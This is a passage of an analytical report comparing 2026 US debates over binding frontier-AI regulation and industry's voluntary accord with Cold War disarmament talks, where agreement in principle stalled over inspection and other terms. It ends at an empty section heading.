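# Whether industry endorsement of safety standards delays binding regulation

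## What endorsement, binding regulation and delay mean

Companies facing new regulation often say they support it. Some endorse the general idea of rules, while others endorse a code they wrote themselves, a competitor's plan or a particular bill. Such support could delay a law by making it seem unnecessary for the time being, or speed it up because legislators find it easier to impose duties that companies have already accepted. This question has long existed in disarmament and in other industries. Since 2023 it has also arisen for artificial intelligence (AI), where leading developers have repeatedly asked for oversight and the United States Congress has passed no general law to provide it.

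On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in Washington, promising internal safety controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board. The accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked Warner's request by objecting. Warner had used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing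 AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

The coincidence does not prove causation. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz objected that the board would have too much power and that the bill left the growing number of state AI laws alone. He also said Congress should not legislate in haste. He seems to have said this before the White House released the accord's text.

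### The terms

An endorsement is a public statement by an actor that it supports a rule, standard or proposal, whatever its motive. The statement alone doesn't show whether the actor means it. Binding regulation is a rule that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. A voluntary commitment is a promise that companies make, on their own or to a government, with no set penalty for breaking it. The September accord is a voluntary commitment by this definition, although Trump called it "morally binding".

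A government can issue a rule without making it binding. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to submit advanced models for federal testing up to 30 days before release, but a company may decline. A government can also impose a binding rule without a new statute. The same month, Trump's administration forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter in which five senators called this approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a framework in statute. The argument over delay is mostly about general rules of that kind, which set out in advance what every company must do.

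Most of the companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. They commonly publish a safety framework, in which they name the severe harms their models might cause (help with biological weapons, for example), explain how they will test for them and set out their precautions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary texts on frontier AI and finds four duties in all of them. The developer must adopt such a framework, assess the risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary. The nine texts include the Seoul commitments, which 20 companies signed in May 2024 and which carry no penalty, and California's S.B. 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law in September 2025. A voluntary commitment and a statute can therefore contain much the same duty.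 CSIS describes the overlap as a "coevolution" between governments and companies, which suggests that it will often be unclear who copied whom.

### Four things a company can endorse

The least specific kind of endorsement is support for a general principle. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) reported that in mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were all calling for more government oversight. An executive can consistently support that principle for years while opposing every actual bill.

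A voluntary standard names specific practices that a company agrees to follow. Under the September accord, an outsider can at least ask whether a company has hired an auditor and set up the board committee. The company can still drop these practices without paying a fine.

A company may also back a rival's proposal. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports that Amodei called in September 2026 for leading firms to slow AI development, and that Altman and Musk also called for letting safety measures catch up. A company that backs a rival's proposal lets the rival choose the subject and take some of the credit, and its support may well depend on other companies doing the same.

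The fourth object of endorsement is a specific bill or enacted law, with duties and dates. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was urging Congress to build on state laws, including a "relatively strong" one in Illinois that Anthropic also supports. The Illinois law is probably S.B. 315, which requires outside evaluation of frontier models, according to CSIS. A company that has endorsed such a law will find it awkward to argue later that outside evaluation is unworkable.

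Agreement in principle is acceptance of a proposal's aim while its terms (numbers, dates, inspection, penalties) remain to be negotiated, and it differs from support for a bill. ArcaMax carried a statement on one federal AI bill from NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies. NetChoice supported the effort in general but wanted changes to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. Someone counting endorsements would list NetChoice as a supporter. But outsiders would rely on the audit to find out whether a developer had complied, so the disagreement concerns much of what would make the bill enforceable.

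### Five places where a rule can get stuck

There are five stages between the first demand for a rule and the first penalty under it, and people can delay the rule at any of them.

1. The rule has to reach the agenda. In September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal already had an AI bill, and Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, found them still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on it. Some House Democrats meanwhile asked Speaker Mike Johnson to put off the recess until AI safeguards had passed, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported.
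2. Legislators have to agree on a draft. Senators Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar spent September on a bill under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not establish what would count as "reasonable". By the morning of 29 September the talks were at a standstill, as Cruz and Klobuchar both told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
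3. The draft has to pass. Opponents of regulation can stop it here, and so can people who want something stronger. On 30 September Senate Democrats blocked a bill on data centres' energy costs that had passed the House by 417 votes to 3. Their complaint, in CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, was that state regulators would only have to consider the standards in it.
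4. The law has to start. Suppose a legislature passes an audit duty that begins in January, and in the autumn moves the date back two years because no one has written the auditing standards. The law is on the books, every company can go on praising it, and no audit takes place.
5. An authority has to enforce it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A state that is busy defending its law in court may be slow to fine anyone under it.

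A law can also pass on time without one of its proposed duties. In July 2025 California's legislators amended S.B. 53 to include a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final text. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, lost its evaluation duty after what CSIS call "fierce opposition". The duty to publish a safety framework was not delayed in either state, but neither yet requires outside evaluation. It makes more sense to date each duty separately than to date "regulation" as a whole, since otherwise a law with few duties that passes quickly will count as prompt regulation and the missing duty will be overlooked.

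### Delay compared with what?

Delay is how much later a binding rule takes effect because companies endorsed the rule or some substitute for it. It equals *T*₁ − *T*₀, where *T*₁ is the date the rule takes effect after the endorsement and *T*₀ is the date it would have taken effect had the companies said nothing. A negative value means the endorsement brought the rule forward. If a legislature takes four years to pass a law and would have taken four years without the endorsement, the delay is zero.

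*T*₀ cannot be observed, so it has to be estimated, either from similar cases without an endorsement or from what was already under way before the endorsement.

The second method works fairly well for 29 September. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November midterm elections as "essentially shut". The same day, Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for a bill that would make developers install an emergency "kill switch", and Senator Rand Paul objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A single objection had therefore stopped an AI bill before the accord existed. Warner's bill would also have needed the consent of the House, which was in recess until early November. AFP's *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*,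 written before the signing, already judged Congress "all but certain" not to pass comprehensive AI legislation before the elections.

So *T*₀ and *T*₁ look nearly the same for the weeks up to the election, and the accord can have caused very little delay in that time. Senators may have known that some deal was coming and waited for it, though nothing in these accounts suggests they did. This is weak evidence about the accord's effect in the months after the election, when people could still cite it, and even weaker evidence about the effect of the promises companies had been making since 2023.

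Four other explanations compete with endorsement, and later evidence counts for little unless it can set them aside.

Laws can be delayed without any help from companies, most obviously by party control but also by election timing. Republicans held both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026 and put innovation ahead of safeguards. In June 2026, many Democrats preferred to wait for the election, when they might claim more of the credit.

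Legislators also have less reason to work on a bill that they expect the president to veto, and Trump suggested in mid-September that he would not sign one with new rules for AI.

The disputes over jurisdiction concern preemption, meaning whether federal law overrides state laws, and which committee gets to write the bill. Cruz wants a federal AI law to deal with the state ones, and the Senate draft would have barred states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks. After the election, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a new select committee on AI, and Cruz, whose own committee would lose the subject, told reporters that the idea "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Both disputes were still unresolved on 4 December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*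 (2026).

Technical difficulty is the last source of delay. Legislators have to decide which companies a law covers, how large a model must be before it counts, and which harms are catastrophic. American bills set the threshold for catastrophic harm at dozens of deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, while the European Union also counts violations of rights and environmental harm. Paul objected to the kill switch partly for this reason, asking whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions.

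These four factors are not cleanly separate from endorsement, which makes its effect harder to isolate. A president may be more comfortable opposing a law when the industry has just promised to police itself, and companies often raise the technical objections. Subtracting the whole effect of a hostile president may therefore also subtract part of the effect of endorsement.

### Three possible answers

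The first possibility is that endorsement delays binding rules. If so, we would expect legislators and officials to cite a company's promise as a reason to wait, and rules to come later than in comparable cases without one. Some of this happened on 29 September, when Johnson, after the White House lunch, committed to no legislation and praised the industry's "statement of principles". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the matter as settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". But Johnson had said on television the day before that there was no need to "hyper-regulate", so the accord gave him support for a position he already held.

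The second possibility is that endorsement hastens binding rules. If so, laws should follow what companies have already accepted, and bills that do so should pass where others fail. The record in the states fits this fairly well. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed California's S.B. 1047, a stricter bill that the industry strongly resisted, and a year later he signed S.B. 53, which is closer to what developers already did. CSIS sees the same pattern across the states. Companies' acceptance may have cleared the way for a law, or companies may have got the weaker law they wanted, and the dates alone fit both readings. Amodei called the September accord only "a start", and its text allows that the steps might become law "over time".

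The third answer is that endorsement follows political pressure and changes little. On this view, companies endorse standards when the public is alarmed or a law is on its way, and the same pressure produces both the endorsements and the laws. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Three days after the accord, Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, described industry leaders bracing for a Congress under Democratic control. If this answer is right, endorsements should cluster just after shocks and just before expected defeats, and laws should pass at about the same time whether or not a given company has endorsed standards.

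Whether endorsement delays regulation may depend on what is endorsed and on the stage of lawmaking. Endorsing a voluntary standard might keep one bill off the agenda, while endorsing a specific text might help another through its final vote. January 2027 will provide an imperfect test, because Democrats will take control of Congress while the accord and the president remain in place. A federal law soon afterwards would suggest that party control had been the main obstacle. If no law follows, the accord will still be only one possible cause, along with the threat of a veto and the dispute over state laws.

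## How agreement in principle stalls over details: disarmament talks since 1946

NetChoice praised a federal AI bill but objected to its audits. Governments responded to proposals in a similar way in the disarmament talks after the Second World War. One government would propose a ban or a limit, and the other would say it shared the aim. They could then argue for years about who would inspect, which step came first, and how many soldiers each side could keep. Since neither government had refused to disarm, neither had to defend a refusal to a public frightened of nuclear war.

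*The diplomacy of disarmament* (Nogee, 1960) describes this pattern in the 1957 exchange over nuclear testing. On 14 June the Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors, offered to stop testing under an international commission with control posts on Soviet soil. The United States did not want a separate test ban. Its officials said they needed more tests to develop a "clean" bomb and missiles that could shoot down other missiles. They still accepted the offer "in principle", then attached conditions. The main condition, which the Western powers set on 2 July and the United States repeated on 21 August, was that everyone also stop producing fissionable material (uranium or plutonium) for weapons, under inspection. American officials knew that the Soviet Union objected to inspection of its atomic plants.

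In the spring of 1958 President Eisenhower proposed technical talks on detecting tests without insisting on this condition, and early in 1959 the United States formally dropped it. So the condition held up talks for less than a year. A flat refusal might not have led to talks any sooner, but it would have done more political damage. India had raised the danger of fallout at the United Nations in April 1954, and a month later Marshall Islanders petitioned the UN about American tests in their islands. Nogee thought that a hostile vote in the General Assembly was a serious propaganda defeat for either superpower, even though it had no legal force.

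### The Baruch Plan and the "joker"

In January 1946 the General Assembly voted unanimously to create a commission to plan the elimination of atomic weapons. On 14 June Bernard Baruch presented the American plan. An international authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and its reactors, and would have the sole right to do atomic research. The Soviet Union proposed a short treaty outlawing atomic weapons immediately, with very little inspection.

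Each plan required the other government to take the larger risk. Baruch's plan would have permanently barred Soviet scientists from the research needed for a bomb, while the Americans would have kept what they already knew. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. The commission reported in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse.

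Nogee, a political scientist at the University of Houston, used the word "joker" for a clause that the other side could not accept. A government would propose a plan with wide popular appeal and include one such clause. When the other government rejected the plan, the first could accuse it of opposing disarmament. Nogee published this thesis in 1960, two years before he and John Spanier published *The Politics of Disarmament: A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship*.

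The thesis explains why the two sides kept moving closer on single issues for fourteen years but never reached an agreement. Nogee argued that a government could safely make a concession once it had a new joker ready, meaning a term the other side would have to reject. In 1948, for example, the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky proposed that the major powers all cut their forces by one third. The Soviet army was so much larger that equal percentage cuts, though they sounded fair, would have left the West permanently behind.

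Almost any rejected clause can look afterwards like a joker, a clause included to make the other side refuse. Baruch's plan would have barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment of a violator. Nogee counted this as the American joker, partly because the Western powers could have acted against a violator in self-defence anyway. He allowed that it might have been a bargaining point that the Americans would have dropped if the Soviet Union had accepted the rest, but they never offered to drop it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) sees "every sign" that the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal report, on which Baruch's plan drew, was seriously meant. These judgments can both be right, because the report did not contain the veto clause.

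Stronger evidence for the thesis would show an official choosing a proposal because he expected the other side to refuse it. A little such evidence exists. An American chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, an advocacy organisation, records a suggestion made in about 1954 on behalf of Anthony Eden, then Britain's foreign secretary, that the West could offer the Soviet Union a moratorium on tests "without risk of acceptance and with propaganda advantage". An American memorandum advised against the offer, and the secretary of state agreed. Some officials did think as Nogee described, although others overruled them in this case.

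### The force ceilings of 1955

In May 1952 the United States, Britain and France proposed limits on the size of armies, with China, the Soviet Union and the United States each keeping between 1 million and 1.5 million men. The Soviet Union barely considered the idea and kept asking for its one-third cut. From 1954 the three Western powers, Canada and the Soviet Union negotiated in private in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. On 11 June 1954 Britain and France proposed there that nuclear disarmament proceed in step with cuts in conventional forces. The Soviet Union rejected this plan at first but changed its position on 30 September, according to another paper in ICAAD's archive.

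On 10 May 1955 Soviet negotiators accepted most of what the West had asked for, including the range of 1 to 1.5 million men and an Anglo-French timetable for nuclear disarmament. Under the timetable, states would renounce the use of nuclear weapons after three quarters of the conventional cuts and eliminate the weapons when the cuts were complete. The negotiators also conceded, publicly and for the first time, that no known inspection system could find a hidden store of bombs.

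The proposal required states with military bases in other countries to commit to closing them. Nogee read this as a demand to dissolve NATO and its counterpart in Southeast Asia, and therefore considered it a joker. But the demand could have been sincere. West Germany had joined NATO that month, and a Soviet government worried about its own safety had reason to want American troops out of Europe.

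At the Geneva summit in July, Eisenhower responded with a proposal on a different subject, "Open Skies", under which the two countries would exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air. The United States outlined the plan to the subcommittee on 30 August, and the Soviet Union rejected it, according to a third paper held by ICAAD. On 6 September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position the United States had taken before Geneva. He did not disavow the force ceilings, but he no longer stood by them, four months after the Soviet Union had accepted the figures.

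In Nogee's account of the next two years, each government kept accepting the other's latest figure and then adding a new condition.

| Date | Proposed by | Limit for the Soviet and American forces | Condition or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1952 | Western powers | 1 to 1.5 million each | Part of a wider Western programme |
| May 1955 | Soviet Union | 1 to 1.5 million each | Closure of foreign bases |
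| 1956 | United States | 2.5 million each | Further cuts only after political settlements |
| April 1957 | Soviet Union | 2.5 million each | A second stage at 1.5 million |
| Summer 1957 | United States | 2.5 million each | Later stages at 2.1 and 1.7 million, as political disputes were settled |

Stassen's defence in 1956 was that the Soviet Union had adopted a Western figure without the conditions attached to it. This is a reasonable complaint, since a ceiling of 1.5 million men means something different without inspectors. But Soviet negotiators had by then dropped conditions of their own. A Western delegate acknowledged in the subcommittee that they no longer required political settlements first or tied conventional cuts to nuclear ones (United Nations, 1956). His remaining complaint was mainly about inspection.

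There was also a technical case for the American reservation. Stockpiles had grown too large for anyone to account for all the material, as the Soviets acknowledged in their own proposal, and Stassen told the subcommittee that earlier discussions of inspection might be out of date. American officials disagreed about what to do. In a *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations*, Lodge urged Stassen to get permission to lift the reservation, particularly on conventional cuts and the prohibition of nuclear weapons.

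The Americans also had less respectable private motives. The political scientist James Fearon, drawing on later histories, reports that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supported Open Skies as a way to deflect public and allied pressure for arms control while the United States continued an arms race in which it was doing well. The Americans therefore had a political reason to stall, but in public they needed to mention only their technical reason to reconsider, which was sound.

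### The agreed principles of 1961

In 1961 the American and Soviet governments tried to agree on principles before drafting a treaty. John McCloy, President Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, met Soviet officials in Washington in June, in Moscow in July and in New York from 6 to 19 September. They produced a joint statement, which the United Nations (1961) circulated to its members as guidance for disarmament negotiations whenever they resumed.

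McCloy and the Soviet negotiator, Valerian Zorin, were both concerned about who would be blamed if the talks failed. On 13 September Zorin complained that the Americans had never commented on a Soviet draft of 27 July. The next day McCloy went through the records to show that he had commented on it three times, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961). He then handed over a preamble that closely followed the Soviet wording. By 18 September Zorin had accepted the whole American draft except for one sentence, according to a note to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*.

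That sentence was about the forces each country would keep. McCloy wanted inspectors to watch the destruction of the rest and also to verify that the remaining forces stayed within the agreed levels. Suppose a country declares 3 million soldiers and promises to cut them to 2 million. Inspectors can watch a million men go home, but if they can't inspect the remaining army, they can't tell whether it has 2 million men or 3 million, because they never knew how many there were at the start. The Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) records Khrushchev telling McCloy in July that verification should correspond to each stage of the reductions. Soviet officials feared that anything wider would expose their military secrets. Nogee thought the fear justified, since Western countries were much more open and so had less to lose.

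The negotiators took the sentence out, finished the principles on 20 September and set out their disagreement in an exchange of letters the same day. A New Zealand newspaper accurately headed its report *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks* (The Press, 1961). General disarmament never followed, and the missing sentence shows why, since without it nobody could have checked the main promise of a treaty. To their credit, both men had put their disagreement in writing, so anyone who read the letters together with the principles would have known how little had been settled.

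### Three inspections or seven

The talks on nuclear tests got much further, because both sides accepted inspection and disagreed over how much there should be. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and agreed on a system for monitoring a ban. Political talks began on 31 October, and at about the same time the nuclear powers stopped testing, though they had no treaty. According to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a set of case studies from the American research organisation CNA, this moratorium lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

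American data from a 1958 test series soon complicated the scientists' agreement, suggesting that the monitoring system would have more trouble with underground explosions than the experts had thought. Later studies suggested that a bomb set off in a large cavern could produce a signal much like an earthquake's. An inspector might have to visit the site to determine which it was, so the number of visits a year became the central dispute.

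In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer and said the West wanted to send in spies. By February 1963 it was again willing to discuss two or three, and the United States had come down to seven. In April the American and British ambassadors reportedly took Khrushchev a compromise of 30 inspections over seven years, or a little over four a year. This figure comes from unnamed sources in a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, in Papers Past.

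It seems absurd that the United States and the Soviet Union could both accept inspections under a test ban and then fail to agree on whether to have three or seven. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 comment in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, made roughly this point. It argued that the United States, by asking for only seven, had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed few inspections, and that the Soviet Union had admitted it could accept some. Seven was not a scientific threshold, since Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

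American senators insisted on inspection inside the Soviet Union before they would consider a complete ban. Khrushchev did not trust inspectors not to spy, and he told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese will go for the cheese. The two sides also had not agreed on how inspectors would conduct their visits, so a compromise at five visits would still have left them without a treaty.

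The negotiators ended the deadlock over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the ban, so both countries could continue them. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, that he would permit no inspections. The two replied that their governments would accept, as a first step, a ban without inspections on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, according to an *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian. Each government could detect such tests from outside the other's territory and resume its own if the other cheated. The governments signed the treaty 21 days after the talks opened, as ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) recounts from interviews with diplomats.

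Eisenhower had suggested a similar ban, on tests in the atmosphere and under water, in April 1959, so a workable treaty was available in outline the whole time the two governments were arguing over a complete ban. This does not establish that their shared support for a complete ban delayed the partial one by four years. Kennedy and Khrushchev had also been through the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, and Khrushchev signalled only in July 1963 that he would leave underground tests out.

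### Why a government that wants a deal also holds out

Nogee saw demands that block agreement mainly as a tactic. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) showed that governments that sincerely want an agreement may also block one, and that they have more reason to block it if they expect it to last longer.

His model has two states and two possible deals. Both states would rather have either deal than none, but they disagree about which is better. Each can concede or hold out, and while they hold out, both suffer from having no agreement. Once one concedes, they begin to carry out the deal, and each is then tempted to cheat.

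Take the cheating first. A state that cheats gains *a* per year until the other notices, which takes a time Δ, and after that cooperation ends for good. Let *z* be the yearly value of the deal to a state, *c* the yearly cost of having no cooperation, and *r* the rate at which the state discounts the future. The state will keep the deal if

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)].

If detection takes too long, a state gains more by cheating than by complying. When neither deal would survive, neither government has a reason to bargain seriously. Each may as well hold out for ever, or concede everything with no intention of complying. Fearon expected governments in this position to discuss how to make monitoring possible, to sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not to bargain at all. Inspection therefore determines whether any agreement is worth signing, which makes it a poor example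 of a "detail".

Suppose now that monitoring works and both deals would hold. Write *x* and *y* for the yearly value to the first state of its preferred deal and of the other one, on a scale from 0 to 1; the second state gets 1 − *x* or 1 − *y*. If the dispute does not end at once, the expected wait is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

The wait grows as the discount rate *r* falls. Fearon gives an example in which winning the dispute is worth 20 percent more than losing it (*x* = 1, *y* = 0, and both costs equal 5). The expected wait is one year with a discount rate of 10 percent a year, and five years with a rate of 2 percent. At the lower rate, governments want an agreement as much as before, but they care more about the distant future, so the better deal is worth more to them and another year of waiting is easier to bear.

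In a second version of the model, each state knows how much going without a deal hurts it, but not how much it hurts the other. A state that is hurt less holds out longer and tends to get its way, so states hold out to show that they can tolerate waiting. Stalling is therefore especially hard to interpret, because a government that badly wants a treaty has a reason to act for a while as if it did not need one.

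Fearon reads the 1950s differently from Nogee and from Matthew Evangelista, a historian of arms control who concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching. In June 1955, a month after the Soviet proposals, Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes the memo as evidence that Dulles was waiting for better terms. The memo fits that interpretation well, but it would also fit if Dulles expected to win outright and wanted no agreement in the meantime, so I would not rest much on it alone.

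The model also fits the test ban poorly because it allows only two deals, while the number of inspections could have been four, five or six. Fearon concedes that when governments can offer any compromise, theory gives no clear prediction, and in some models they agree at once. He explains real stand-offs by suggesting that a leader may need the consent of several agencies and interest groups for each new offer, which makes new offers harder to make. Kennedy's divided officials and sceptical senators fit this description. Tingley later found a related effect when one side expects the other to grow stronger. In that case, a greater chance of continued dealings can make conflict more likely.

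### The Shannon mandate, 1995 to 2026

A ban on producing fissile material for weapons should fit Fearon's argument, because governments would expect it to last for decades. In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, appointed the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to consult its members about such a treaty. They disagreed about whether it should cover existing material. UNIDIR's *Understanding Disarmament* (2023) notes that even the common name "cut-off treaty" is contentious, because it suggests a ban on future production only. Such a ban would let every country keep the stock it had, which would be better for countries with large stocks.

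On 23 March 1995 the Conference accepted Shannon's report (reproduced by the Acronym Institute) and agreed to set up a negotiating committee, leaving the argument over existing stocks for the committee to resolve. Supporters of a narrow mandate hoped this would at least get talks started, but the committee "never got off the ground", according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty*.

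Thirty-one years later there is still no fissile material treaty. In June 2024 the Conference created five subsidiary bodies to advance work across its whole agenda, in a decision reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). In October 2025 Canada, Germany and the Netherlands submitted a draft decision, *Treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (United Nations, 2025), asking the General Assembly to put the treaty on the provisional agenda of its next session. According to a working paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the past three decades have seen "substantial work" on definitions and scope. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without agreement in May 2026, as those of 2015 and 2022 had, according to Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks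 fail* (2026).

Fearon's model explains why a country with a small stock would fight over the terms, but it explains less well why negotiations have never properly begun. Part of the reason is that the Conference decides by consensus, so one member can prevent negotiations from starting. This also makes it easy for the other members to support the treaty, because a government that privately dislikes the ban can endorse it every year, confident that another will block it.

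Voluntary restraint has meanwhile achieved part of what the treaty was meant to do. *Strat View* (2026), published by the Pakistani institute CISS, reports an American complaint that China is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. If so, the other four have stopped without a treaty requiring it. Their moratoria may have made a treaty seem less urgent. It is just as possible that they stopped because they had enough material, and would have been no keener on a treaty without the moratoria.

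### What a stall can show about intent

A long dispute over terms may mean that a government never wanted the agreement, wants better terms, or doubts that anybody could enforce it. The length of the dispute doesn't show which explanation is right. Fearon's argument is even a mild reason for optimism, because governments seldom fight hard over the terms of a deal they expect to collapse.

A rejected offer is weak evidence of a party's intentions too. On 29 August 1957 the Western powers presented a disarmament package. Days later Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, warned that Soviet leaders would see it as heavily weighted towards the West, and that a refusal would not be a fair test of whether they wanted an agreement. In November he still believed that they genuinely sought a first step. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* relayed both views to the National Security Council,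 which advised the president.

A government's response when the other side accepts its terms is more informative. By this test, the American retreat from the 1952 ceilings and the Soviet withdrawal of an offer of three inspections in 1963 both look bad. But the Americans retreated after stockpiles had become impossible to trace, and the Soviet withdrawal came three weeks before a treaty. Objections about inspection need particular care. Fearon notes that American military officers who opposed the missile talks of the early 1970s often cited monitoring problems as an acceptable cover for disliking the terms. But the same objection was sound in 1961, when a treaty without inspection of the remaining forces could not have been checked.

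Private papers give the strongest evidence of motive, but they usually appear decades too late to help negotiators. A stall also doesn't reliably predict how talks will end. Some disputes that looked just as hopeless, including those over intermediate-range missiles and chemical weapons, ended in treaties.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a state can put off the obligation for as long as it keeps arguing over inspection. But a legislature can impose an audit on a company that still objects to it. When a bill stalls over details, the company's objections can explain the delay only if legislators chose to wait for its consent or the company persuaded enough of them to vote its way.

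## When accepting a rival's offer led to a treaty

Nogee's "jokers", clauses a government included so that the other side would refuse, worked only as long as the other side refused. In the summer of 1987 the Soviet Union accepted two American proposals that many officials had expected it to keep rejecting: one to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, and one to let inspectors into suspected chemical weapons sites at short notice. Both led to treaties, although the United States weakened its own inspection proposal before the chemical weapons treaty was finished.

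### The zero option

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit targets across western Europe. In response, the NATO allies decided in December 1979 to base 572 American missiles in Europe from late 1983 and to have the United States negotiate limits on such weapons in the meantime. Protests against the American missiles grew so large that in May 1981 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, threatened to resign if his party stopped supporting the plan.

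Reagan announced on 18 November 1981 that the United States would cancel its planned missile deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types of missile. He had approved these terms two days earlier in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 15* (1981). Under this "zero option", the Soviet Union would scrap about 1,100 missiles, and the United States would give up missiles it had not yet deployed. The Soviet government rejected the offer immediately.

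The best evidence that American officials expected this answer is a memo of 10 November, before the speech, in which the head of the CIA's arms control staff briefed his director for the meeting that would settle the American position. The memo, the CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981), reported a general consensus that no conceivable agreement was both negotiable with the Soviets and in the American interest. The talks should therefore serve political aims first, by keeping allied governments behind the deployment and convincing the public that Soviet intransigence made agreement impossible.

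Some officials later went further. According to the historian Wittner in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Thomas Graham of the American arms control agency called the offer "a formula for stalemate". Douglas MacEachin of the CIA said he knew first-hand that some of its designers had wanted a proposal the Soviets would reject. Other officials denied this, Wittner writes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. All of them spoke after the event, when they had reputations to protect, so the memo deserves more weight.

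But an official can expect a refusal without wanting one. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger at first feared that the Soviets would accept, according to his assistant Richard Perle, who had championed the idea. By 13 October 1981 Weinberger was telling the National Security Council that the United States would gain either way, because the Soviets would take the blame if they refused and an agreement would restore the military balance. Perle had less reason to worry, because he thought the new missiles made little military sense and doubted that European governments would ever take them.

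Reagan seems to have wanted what the offer proposed. Fischer argues in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative* that Reagan abhorred nuclear weapons and saw the offer as a first step towards abolishing them, an aim most of his advisers opposed. The offer therefore had both sincere and strategic supporters in his government. They could work together easily while they expected the Soviets to refuse, because they would have to choose between a treaty and the missiles only if the Soviets accepted.

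Britain's support for the zero option was strategic. British officials believed NATO needed the new missiles whatever the Soviet Union did with its own. Margaret Thatcher still welcomed the proposal within hours of Reagan's speech, though she hoped it would never happen. The historian Barton explains in *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies* that she wanted to stay close to the United States, which had promised to keep British nuclear weapons out of the talks. Gillmore, a British diplomat, had warned the allies in September 1981 that their public posture might begin to determine their negotiating position.

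### From refusal to signature

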